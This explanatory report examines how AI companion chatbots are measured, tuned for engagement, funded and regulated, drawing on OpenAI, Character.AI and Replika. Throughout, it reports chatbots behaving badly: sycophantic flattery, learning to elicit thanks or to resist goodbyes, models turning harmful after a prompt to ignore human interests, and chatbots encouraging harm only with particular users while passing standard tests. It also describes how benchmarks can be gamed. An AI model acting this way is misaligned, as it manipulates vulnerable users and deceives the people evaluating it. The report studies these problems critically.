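Chat logs contain some clues about a user's life outside the app. Time stamps would show that Lena was typing at two in the morning, but a nurse on night shifts would produce similar time stamps. Logs cannot show whether a user saw her friends that week unless she mentions it, and Lena's sister will never appear in the company's data.

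Averages can hide serious harm to a small group of users. If 98% of users gain half a point on a wellbeing scale and 2% lose ten points, the average still rises by 0.29. Analyzing subgroups would help, but the company would need to know who was vulnerable, which many users would not want it to record. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 64%.

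### What OpenAI measures

In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

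Dropping time spent as a goal is an improvement because it removes the reason to drag out a conversation. The claim about return visits is weaker, because HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw, also did well on return visits.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced a reminder that appears in long sessions and asks whether it is a good time for a break. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a break gives system 2 a chance to take over, so the reminder can also be used as a measurement. If many people leave as soon as they see it, the chat was probably keeping them longer than they wanted. OpenAI's example had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither clearly means "stop", so the clicks would be harder to interpret.

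OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year, gave estimates of how many people showed signs of trouble.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Platformer calculated that the second figure amounts to 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. Some users showed both signs and are counted in both groups.

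These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because people with psychosis use chatbots too and OpenAI reported no comparison group. OpenAI defines unhealthy reliance as an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, much of which a classifier can only infer from what people type. OpenAI calls the numbers its best current estimates and warns that they could change materially. It also has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, as in screening for a rare disease.

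The company also reported that an updated GPT-5 handled such conversations better. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader judged 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than from the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI estimated that such replies fell by about 80% in real use. Experts agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of their judgments in these sensitive areas, but two people deciding by coin toss would agree half the time.

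All of these are measures of replies. If ChatGPT encourages a lonely user to see her friends, the reply counts as a success whether or not she sees them. Still, OpenAI made emotional reliance part of the standard tests for future models, whereas in April 2025 its release checks had not included a test for sycophancy. According to an addendum to GPT-5's system card, a document that describes a model's safety testing, another language model checks whether replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence.

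One small result shows why companies cannot rely on users' preferences to decide which safety features to keep. OpenAI developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them, so a company that kept only the changes users preferred would have had no reason to keep the summaries.

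### Asking whether it worked, and asking again later

Task completion, the goal OpenAI described, would have counted as a success the advice that Chai's labels marked down, because Omar had done what he came for when he closed the app to ring his brother. It also catches a chatbot that takes 20 messages to give a two-message answer. But if the evidence of completion is a closing "thanks", a chatbot can learn to prompt for thanks, much as Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye when people gave hearts for farewells. Measuring completion also requires knowing what the user wanted, which means either asking her or having software read the conversation. And many people come to a companion for the conversation itself, so there is no task to complete when, for example, Lena wants company at ten in the evening.

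Companies could ask people later whether they regret the time they spent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the product's moreishness, p, can be calculated from the gap between how long a user wanted to spend and how long she did. If she wanted 10 exchanges and had 14, the gap of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. They warn against simply minimising regret, since an app that nobody opens causes none. In the example of the warmer character, the user also does best with a little unwanted use. A company could flatter its results by asking straight after a pleasant chat, or by asking only people who are still active. Even an honest survey would miss harm that people have not noticed, such as a false belief they still hold. The company would also have to wait weeks for results and keep contact details for people who have left.

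Wellbeing surveys go further because they can cover sleep, loneliness and time with other people. In an A/B test, they would compare randomly assigned groups. If all 10,000 people in each group responded, a company could detect a difference of 0.04 standard deviations with 80% power. If only 5% responded, the smallest difference it could detect with the same power would be about 0.18 standard deviations, larger than most of the effects in the month-long trials. Respondents might also differ between the groups, especially if one version had driven away the unhappiest users.

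Wellbeing surveys become less trustworthy once a company trains its chatbot on the results. A chatbot rewarded for high scores could learn to tell people how well they are doing just before the questionnaire arrives. The answers are also sensitive health information, so users may reasonably prefer that an outside researcher hold them.

Because a company has far more data on use than on satisfaction, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a sample of people across many past product changes to see whether the changes that raised engagement also raised satisfaction. If they did, engagement is a fairly safe guide for that product; otherwise, the company should rely on it less. Within a single version, satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls would suggest a valuable product that people find hard to stop using.

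### Keeping a comparison group and setting limits

To catch slow effects, a company can keep a small share of users on an older version for six months or a year. This is the best remedy for the problem of twenty small changes because it compares the latest version with the starting point. A service with 11 million users would reach the 110,000 in the earlier example by keeping 1% of them on the older version.

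The main drawback of a long comparison is the time it takes. Some users also go without improvements, which becomes hard to justify if the newer version is safer. A long comparison also measures only what the company chooses to record. If the company records only retention for a year, it will find the version that best retains people for a year. And comparing two versions of a companion app cannot show whether either is better than having no companion at all. Testing that requires some people to go without, as in the trial in which Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks.

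Guardrail metrics are easier to adopt because they fit into the tests companies already run. A team might refuse to release a version that increases the share of users chatting between two and five in the morning, the number who try to leave and get drawn back, or the number whose messages suggest dependence. But guardrails can only cover harms that someone has thought of, and monitoring for dependence means scanning users' private conversations.

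A guardrail rule works better if it requires the team to rule out an increase in harm above a size stated in advance. If the rule requires only that the guardrail show no statistically significant worsening, the easiest way to pass is to run a small test. Suppose a test had 10,000 users in each group, and both groups had exactly 15 cases of serious harm. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 0.11 percentage points, so the data would still be compatible with a rise from 0.15% to 0.26%. Setting a limit in advance is also useful because it makes the team discuss how much additional harm it would tolerate, even if that discussion is uncomfortable.

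### Testing the chatbot before release

A company can also test a chatbot on prepared conversations before real users talk to it. This takes hours instead of months and doesn't expose anyone's private life.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built such a test for companionship in *INTIMA*. They found 698 posts on a ChatGPT forum that contained the word "companion", selected 53 with detailed personal accounts, and used these to list behaviours such as naming the chatbot, expressing love or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours.

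Another language model, Qwen-3, graded each reply as low, medium or high on a set of traits. Four of them reinforce companionship: flattery or excessive agreement, claims to human-like feelings, attempts to keep the user talking, and suggestions that the chatbot is better than people. Four others maintain boundaries, for example by referring the user to other people or declining to act as a human.

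The four models tested in 2025, all since superseded, reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma-3 replied that this brightened its day, "in a manner of speaking". Claude said it was glad to help and encouraged the user to nurture human connections too.

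Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person in messages about love and friendship, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users mentioned loneliness, grief or mental illness. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries in those cases. A single overall score would have hidden this difference.

INTIMA detects when a chatbot answers "I love you" with "I love you too", but it doesn't measure whether that reply is harmful. It also counts a follow-up question as a retention strategy if the question goes beyond what the user needed to know, although good friends often ask such questions. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, much warmer chatbots increased attachment but made no clear difference to average wellbeing, so a high companionship score alone is weak evidence of harm.

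Each model also gave only one reply per prompt, and only one judge graded it. Longer replies tended to score higher on every trait. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA's labels with a panel of three judges and took the majority verdict. All three gave different grades in only about 1.57% of cases, which is reassuring, but that figure excludes cases where one judge disagreed with the other two.

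HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, tests whether a model protects its users' wellbeing, both by default and when instructed to do the opposite (Rumage, 2025). According to ForkLog, all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 10 began to act harmfully after a simple prompt to ignore human interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably after that prompt.

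Many companion apps run on a general model with the app's own instructions added. xAI told its Ani character to be extremely jealous, and testing the same model without those instructions would reveal little about Ani. A useful test therefore has to cover the product as people use it, including the character's instructions, memory and notifications.

INTIMA tests single replies, so it also misses anything that builds up over time. Encouraging someone to stay a little longer is harmless once but worrying the thirtieth time. OpenAI said in 2025 that it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by having a language model play a teenage or adult user for six turns. Its 809 measures, drawn from 26 benchmarks, cover physical, social and psychological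 effects. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that looked for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations that looked for harm.

The simulated users put pressure on the chatbot, and the scenarios deliberately give it a chance to fail, so the result does not mean that these models harm people in almost half of their conversations. In the cases that human experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the automated judge's 83.3% of the time. The test conversations are also only six turns long, which is short compared with a year of evening conversations, and simulated users can't lose sleep or friends.

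Public benchmarks are fairly easy to game. A company could train its chatbot on the prompts, or close imitations of them, and raise its score without changing much else. It could also teach the chatbot to add a stock line about seeing friends to an otherwise clingy reply. In INTIMA, o3-mini told a grateful user that it was "always ready to listen" and, in the same message, that they deserved support from those around them. Williams and colleagues' chatbots, which encouraged harm only in conversations with particular users, did well on standard tests without being trained for them. Private test conversations that change regularly would help, as would checking whether benchmark scores predict outcomes for real people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues regard linking chatbot behaviour to human outcomes as future work.

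### What researchers and companies propose

The September 2026 report by Linthicum and colleagues came out of a November 2025 workshop whose participants included OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI, universities, and civil society groups such as Common Sense Media. The report recommends that companies build safeguards and that academics produce shared benchmarks and studies that follow people over time.

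It also calls for closer partnerships between companies and academics. Companies have the data on real use, while academics can offer independence that a company's own studies often lack. Such a partnership could solve several of the problems above. The company could randomly assign users to different versions of the app, and a university could hold their answers about wellbeing and publish the results. How well this worked would depend largely on who chose the questions and whether the company could stop publication.

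A theme of the workshop was that companions should be places to practise human connection, not replace it. This suggests measuring whether people have more contact with others after a few months of use, which session length and retention don't capture. By that standard, the evening when Lena left the app closed and went to dinner would count as a success.

The participants disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play between adults and chatbots, how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and when protecting adults becomes paternalistic. More data will not settle these questions, and the answers affect how anyone scores a chatbot. For example, a company has to decide whether it wants its chatbot to say "I'm here anytime you need me" before it can grade that reply.

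## Why companies keep or change these targets

A companion app has to compute every reply, whereas a social network can show the same photograph to another million people for almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points to computing costs that rise with every conversation. So whether a company gains from keeping someone talking depends on how it charges and what its model costs to run.

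### What different kinds of income reward

An app funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it, because it can show them more adverts. Income from in-app purchases, such as gifts for a character or extra messages, depends less on time than on how much the user cares about the character. A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether the subscriber talks for five hours a month or sixty. The company wants her to renew, but every message she sends adds to its costs.

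Suppose a companion app offers voice calls that cost the company 20 cents an hour in computing. Marek talks to his companion for 60 hours a month, which costs $12. Ines talks to hers for 5 hours, which costs $1.

| How the app earns money | Income from Marek | Profit on Marek | Income from Ines | Profit on Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts, at 25 cents an hour | $15.00 | $3.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 |
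| Gifts and extra messages | $20.00 | $8.00 | $0.00 | −$1.00 |
| Monthly subscription | $9.99 | −$2.01 | $9.99 | $8.99 |

An extra hour of use by Marek earns the company 5 cents if it runs adverts, but loses it 20 cents if he pays a subscription. As with a gym membership, the most profitable subscriber pays every month and rarely uses the service. But people who never use the app eventually cancel, so a subscription company has a reason to keep users attached without keeping them talking. It can do this with a good-morning message from the character, which costs very little to send.

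These incentives change with costs. If a call cost 5 cents an hour, Marek's calls would cost the company $3 a month, and it would earn $6.99 from his subscription. The company would have little reason to discourage him from talking longer, although it would still have no direct reason to encourage him.

Most apps combine several kinds of income. The investment research firm Sacra reports in its profile *character ai* that sustained engagement often leads Character.AI users to subscribe when they reach the limits of the free version or want premium features. So a company may want free users to keep talking until they reach the paywall, even if it earns nothing extra when subscribers talk for longer.

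Investors can also value heavy use before it earns any money. When Character.AI was looking for a buyer or new funding in 2025, PYMNTS calculated that a $1 billion valuation would be 33 times the company's recent annual revenue. A buyer at that price would be betting on later turning users' time into more income than current subscriptions bring in.

Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues in *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?* that these companies also want long conversations for the training data they supply. Chai's experience supports this up to a point, since more data made its reward model better at lengthening conversations. But Carlton also writes that AI platforms have moved away from advertising, which is no longer true of Character.AI or ChatGPT.

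### OpenAI after the rollback

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but people continued to use the milder version that replaced it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, but they were a reason to change the model, and they would not have appeared in any retention figure.

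In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation.

Some users hated GPT-5. They found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend, partly because OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o when GPT-5 launched. Within days, Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch how many people used it when deciding when to retire it.

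By mid-October Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT. He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and it planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. Customers could also choose a personality, such as "candid" or "quirky".

That same month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the newspaper that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

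Faster answers or better image generation might raise daily users by 5% without making the chatbot more flattering. The target was also for daily users rather than time spent, which OpenAI had said it cared less about. But Turley tied the target to a complaint about the safer model, and a team that read both would naturally look at warmth first. The report does not describe what the teams then changed, so it is evidence of pressure but not of a harmful design. OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in January that daily and weekly users were still reaching record highs, but did not say whether the company had met the 5% goal (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*).

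OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Three days earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that, according to OpenAI, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day. He estimated this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, the number would be about 800,000.

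The percentage also understates the group's importance. OpenAI had kept GPT-4o for paying customers, so most of the users counted could not have chosen it. A count of users also doesn't distinguish those who slightly preferred its style from those who thought of it as a partner. To avoid losing it, some users tried to build their own copies with the version still available to software developers.

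OpenAI said it had designed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the demand for warmth in mind, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It dropped the old model without insisting on the cooler one. Whether this compromise was good for people depends a lot on the default settings and how OpenAI chooses them.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

The biggest change since then is in how ChatGPT makes money. OpenAI introduced adverts in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to pay for the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that in October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives an annual rate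 of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. These rates project a short period's revenue over a full year, so basing one on a shopping holiday makes revenue look higher.

Advertising usually gives a company a reason to maximise the time people spend on its product, but the incentive for ChatGPT may be more specific. Friar writes that adverts have value when people are close to a decision. Someone comparing washing machines for three minutes is worth more to an advertiser than someone who spends the evening talking about a break-up. When OpenAI announced the adverts, it also said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would keep adverts away from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

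A rough comparison supports the idea that time spent in an app is not worth much to advertisers by itself. ChatGPT's adverts bring in $3 billion a year from 1.2 billion weekly users, or about $2.50 per user. Character.AI's adverts brought in about $2.5 million in August 2026 from roughly 12 million monthly users, which is also about $2.50 per user per year, although its active users averaged two hours a day. If advertisers paid mainly for time, Character.AI should have earned far more per user. This is only a hint, because the two companies count users differently and Character.AI's audience was young.

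Advertising still gives OpenAI a reason to care about habit. Friar says that as AI turns from a novelty into a habit, use becomes "deeper and more persistent", and that this predictability strengthens the company's finances. A person who tells ChatGPT about her day every evening is more likely to ask it about washing machines too, so the evening chats could be valuable even without adverts in them. A company that promised not to optimise for minutes could still optimise for daily visits.

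### Character.AI's two hours a day

Character.AI went bankrupt despite having some of the highest reported use of any consumer app. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said in a sworn declaration that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that the average active user spent about 120 minutes a day on it, as described in Rijo (2026), *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

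The company had earlier reported 20 million monthly users and 80 minutes a day. Kleinberg and colleagues associate the pattern of fewer people staying for longer with junk food. But the average time would also rise if casual users left and the remaining users kept the same habits. Rijo also points out that it is unclear from the declaration whether its figures come from before or after the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

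Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives more of the company's accounts, as reported by 404 Media. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. It then moved to cheaper chips and adapted openly available models instead of building its own. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month.

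The company's monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. It introduced adverts in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, which did not cover even the average computing bill, and the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

The problem was probably users who didn't subscribe, rather than heavy subscribers. Computing cost an average of about 58 cents a month for each of the 12 million users, so a subscriber who paid $9.99 and used the app ten times as much as average would have cost less than $6. But $2.8 million a month equals only about 280,000 subscriptions at that price, or 2.3% of users. The other 97.7% each brought in perhaps 21 cents a month from adverts, a little over a third of what they cost if their use was about average.

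For a company in that position, longer chats with free users worsened its finances unless those users subscribed or the price of adverts rose. Its managers therefore had reasons to cut costs and sell more, but no simple reason to prefer the longest possible conversation. The claim that engagement targets persist because engagement is profitable fits Character.AI poorly, because the company never really worked out how to make money from the time people spent there.

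### Allegations, settlements and the bankruptcy

Several families sued Character.AI after their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves. The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida. Carlton writes that a chatbot discouraged him from forming relationships with people and encouraged him to take his life. That was the family's allegation, and it was not tested at trial.

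Google and Character.AI agreed to settle claims over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to a 7 January 2026 report listed on Law360's page for one of the lawsuits, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). A settlement ends a case without a ruling on whether the chatbot caused the harm. Companies settle both strong claims and weak ones that would be expensive or embarrassing to fight.

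States brought their own cases, and their claims are also allegations. The Kentucky Attorney General filed a complaint the day after news of the settlement, alleging among other things that children could still get round the age restrictions. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) followed in May, with the state's medical board as a party.

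In October 2025, Character.AI began limiting under-18s' open-ended chats to two hours a day, and from late November it removed them altogether. This went much further than adjusting a chatbot's manner, because the company gave up devoted users and whatever it might have earned from them while it was losing millions of dollars a month. It evidently did so because of lawsuits and regulators, not its own metrics. How well the restriction worked depends on how often children gave a false age.

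The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The documents give some support both to seeing this as a punishment for harming children and to seeing it as proof that companion apps can't make money. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny lists high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Adams wrote that the company had "at all times" struggled with profitability.

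The lawsuits and the losses also made each other worse. Rijo says legal trouble scared off the investors a loss-making company depends on, and Adams says many employees left because they doubted the company's future. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The company has some interest in not blaming its conduct, but the accounts support its claim, since computing alone cost more than all its revenue.

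Two days after the filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that this notice reserved the states' right to object later and was not a lawsuit or a finding.

The winning bid in December included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $2 per monthly user. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* says that adults' chat histories will move to the new owner with the platform and that under-18s' accounts will not. The court must still approve the sale, and hearings are due on 7 and 8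 December.

The company would have shut the platform down if it had not received an acceptable bid. The new owner inherits the same users and similar costs. It could charge more, advertise more, run a cheaper model or sell more inside the chats, and each choice would reward a different kind of conversation.

### When Replika took a feature away

Removing a feature that exploits lonely people can hurt those same people, as happened with Replika. Its maker, Luka, had sold subscriptions that let users have a romantic relationship with their companion, and many subscribers used them for erotic role-play. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and vulnerable people. Days later, users found that their companions had started refusing sexual messages.

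After the change, many Replika users said their companion had the same name and face but no longer behaved like the partner they knew. Some said they were being rejected by someone who had loved them the day before. Moderators of the main Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka gave the old version back to people who had signed up before 1 February, but not to newer users.

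The posts are good evidence that some people suffered badly, but we can't use them to estimate how many, because people who were indifferent or relieved had less reason to write. The distress also doesn't show whether what people lost had been good for them, since people suffer both when they lose friends and when they give up cigarettes.

In its compromise, Luka recognised that someone who is already attached is in a different position from someone who has yet to sign up. A company can stop offering a feature to new users with little harm to anyone. For existing users, it could give several weeks' notice, explain that the change is the company's decision and not the character's, and let people keep their chat histories. All of this was possible in 2023. The reversal also pleased the customers most likely to renew, so we can't tell from it whether the company's motive was kind or commercial.

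Charging for a feature can have a similar effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff at OpenAI, whose technology Replika used in 2020, became concerned when the app began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. A person who depends on a companion is exposed to whatever its maker does, including raising prices, changing models and going bankrupt. This gives a careful company a reason to avoid creating strong dependence, even if the companion is currently helping the user.

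### Whether adults should be free to choose

That episode split OpenAI's staff. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She and some others thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while opponents argued that adults should be able to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

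The case for letting adults choose companion apps is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Adults spend their evenings on many things that do them no measurable good, and novels aren't expected to improve their readers' social lives. A housebound man may know that his companion is software and still prefer it to television. The month-long trials also gave little evidence of harm on average. Protecting people would often mean scanning their most private conversations to decide who needs protection, and a ban would most hurt those with the fewest other sources of company.

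Much of this is right as a defence of the products, but it is a weaker defence of the way companies tune them. A woman who writes a jealous lover into a story has chosen jealousy. If her companion becomes needier after an update because the needier version retained more users, she didn't choose that change and has no way of knowing why it happened. She might keep using the app because she likes the new version, or only because she is attached to the character and can't get the old one back.

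A companion app can learn which users find it hardest to refuse, and it can tell them it will be lonely if they leave. A chocolate display by a supermarket till does neither, though defenders might cite it as a common sales tactic that still leaves customers a choice. In the experiments with simulated users, a chatbot trained on approval could treat a susceptible 2% quite differently from everybody else. An argument based on the choices of typical adults hardly applies to people in that group.

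A company needs to consider the welfare of other people as well as that of its satisfied users. Lena may be free to prefer a companion that always takes her side, but her sister had no say in it. Such effects on others do not usually justify a ban, since people are also free to take bad advice from friends.

Controls like those OpenAI introduced come closer to real choice, because users can see the setting and change it. They would help users more if they covered the behaviour that matters, such as whether a character may message first, object to goodbyes or express jealousy. Companies would still decide the defaults, and could pick those that kept the most people coming back. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings and attachment peaked together, so users who chose the most pleasant setting might also be choosing the one to which they would become most attached. An adult who knows this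 may reasonably accept it.

### How far the law reaches

Most rules on companion apps cover what the chatbot must disclose and what it must do in a crisis. Few address the metrics companies are trying to raise.

| Rule or inquiry | Who is covered | What it requires | Effect on the company's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | Seven companies | Answers about how they earn money from engagement and test for harm | None directly |
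| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | All users | A suicide and self-harm protocol, and regular notices that the chatbot isn't human | None directly |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | All users, with more for known minors | Disclosure, a suicide protocol, and break reminders for minors | None directly |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI, December 2025 | All users, with more for minors and older people | Break reminders, an easy exit, and action on signs of dependence | Forbids some design goals |

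The Federal Trade Commission sent its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked about much that outsiders can't see, including how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and look for harm before and after release. The answers could show whether a company had measured, for example, how a jealous character affects retention. But the inquiry doesn't oblige any company to change its targets, and companies can ask the commission to keep commercial details confidential.

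New York's law applies to software that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation on personal matters. These features are quite close to the ones that produce emotional resonance. Companies may keep using them all, but they must have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

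California's SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. For users they know to be minors, companies must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how long users stayed or how many tried to leave.

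An earlier version of the California bill would also have required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Lawmakers dropped this requirement before they passed the bill. It would have covered some companion-app designs, such as surprise jumps in relationship points. It might also have applied to a great deal of harmless chatbot behavior, because an ordinary follow-up question encourages a reply.

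China's December 2025 draft comes closest to regulating the target, though the final wording may differ. It prohibits providers from designing with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also requires a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers of emotional companionship must offer an easy way to leave and stop promptly when a user asks to, whether by pressing a button or by saying so. On its face, that would forbid a character from answering a goodbye by grabbing the user's arm.

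A ban on designing products to induce dependence would be hard to enforce, because no sensible company would state that goal in a planning document. The document would set a target such as "raise day-30 retention", and dependence may be one of the ways the product meets it. A regulator would need either internal documents like xAI's instructions for Ani or a rule about effects that required the company to measure dependence and keep it below some limit. A rule about intentions can reward a company for not finding out whether its product causes dependence. A rule about effects would at least give the company a reason to check, though it would face all the difficulties of measuring rare, delayed harm.

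Direct limits on particular practices are easier to enforce. An inspector can send an app a thousand goodbyes and count the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did on a similar scale. Obeying the limits would shorten a company's sessions somewhat, but its competitors' sessions would shorten too, so it would have less commercial reason to resist. But each rule covers one known tactic, and a system trained on engagement can learn another.

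### Do reminders and breaks work?

A reminder every three hours will not reach many people, since most regular companion users in the MIT survey kept their sessions under an hour. Even the two hours a day spent on Character.AI were probably spread over several visits. Under New York's rule, Lena would have seen a notice of something she already knew on each day she used the app, and perhaps none on the nights when she was still typing at 2 a.m.

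The reminders would appear in the most extreme sessions. XiaoIce's record conversation lasted 29 and a half hours, which would have triggered nine reminders under a three-hour rule and fourteen under China's two-hour rule. Someone who has talked for six hours may well benefit from an interruption. But a person who uses an app for 50 minutes four times a day would never see a reminder unless the rule counted total daily use.

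Telling people that a chatbot isn't human is also unlikely to help much. Most users already know, and some feel less alone anyway. Thongbue Wongbandue may have believed that Big sis Billie was a woman, and Messenger's AI label did not stop him from setting out to meet her. A label is unlikely to work if the chatbot contradicts it in the next message. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human would have helped him more.

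Break reminders have a better rationale, because they give an impulsive user a moment to think, but there is little evidence from real products. Microsoft mentioned XiaoIce's 30-minute timeout without reporting its effect on users' health, and OpenAI announced its own reminders without saying how many people stopped. Zhao and colleagues' trial used blocking software to take AI away from people, which is a much stronger treatment than a pop-up that users can dismiss in a second.

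Companies could test the timing of reminders fairly cheaply. A law that sets a minimum frequency still allows more frequent reminders, so an app could randomly assign adults to see one after 45 minutes, 90 minutes or three hours, then compare how late they stayed up and whether they were glad of the interruption. It would need to ask users whether they were glad, because its logs would show only that some people left sooner. The wording also matters, because a company that tests ten versions of a reminder and keeps the one that loses the fewest users will have chosen the least effective version while still complying with the law.
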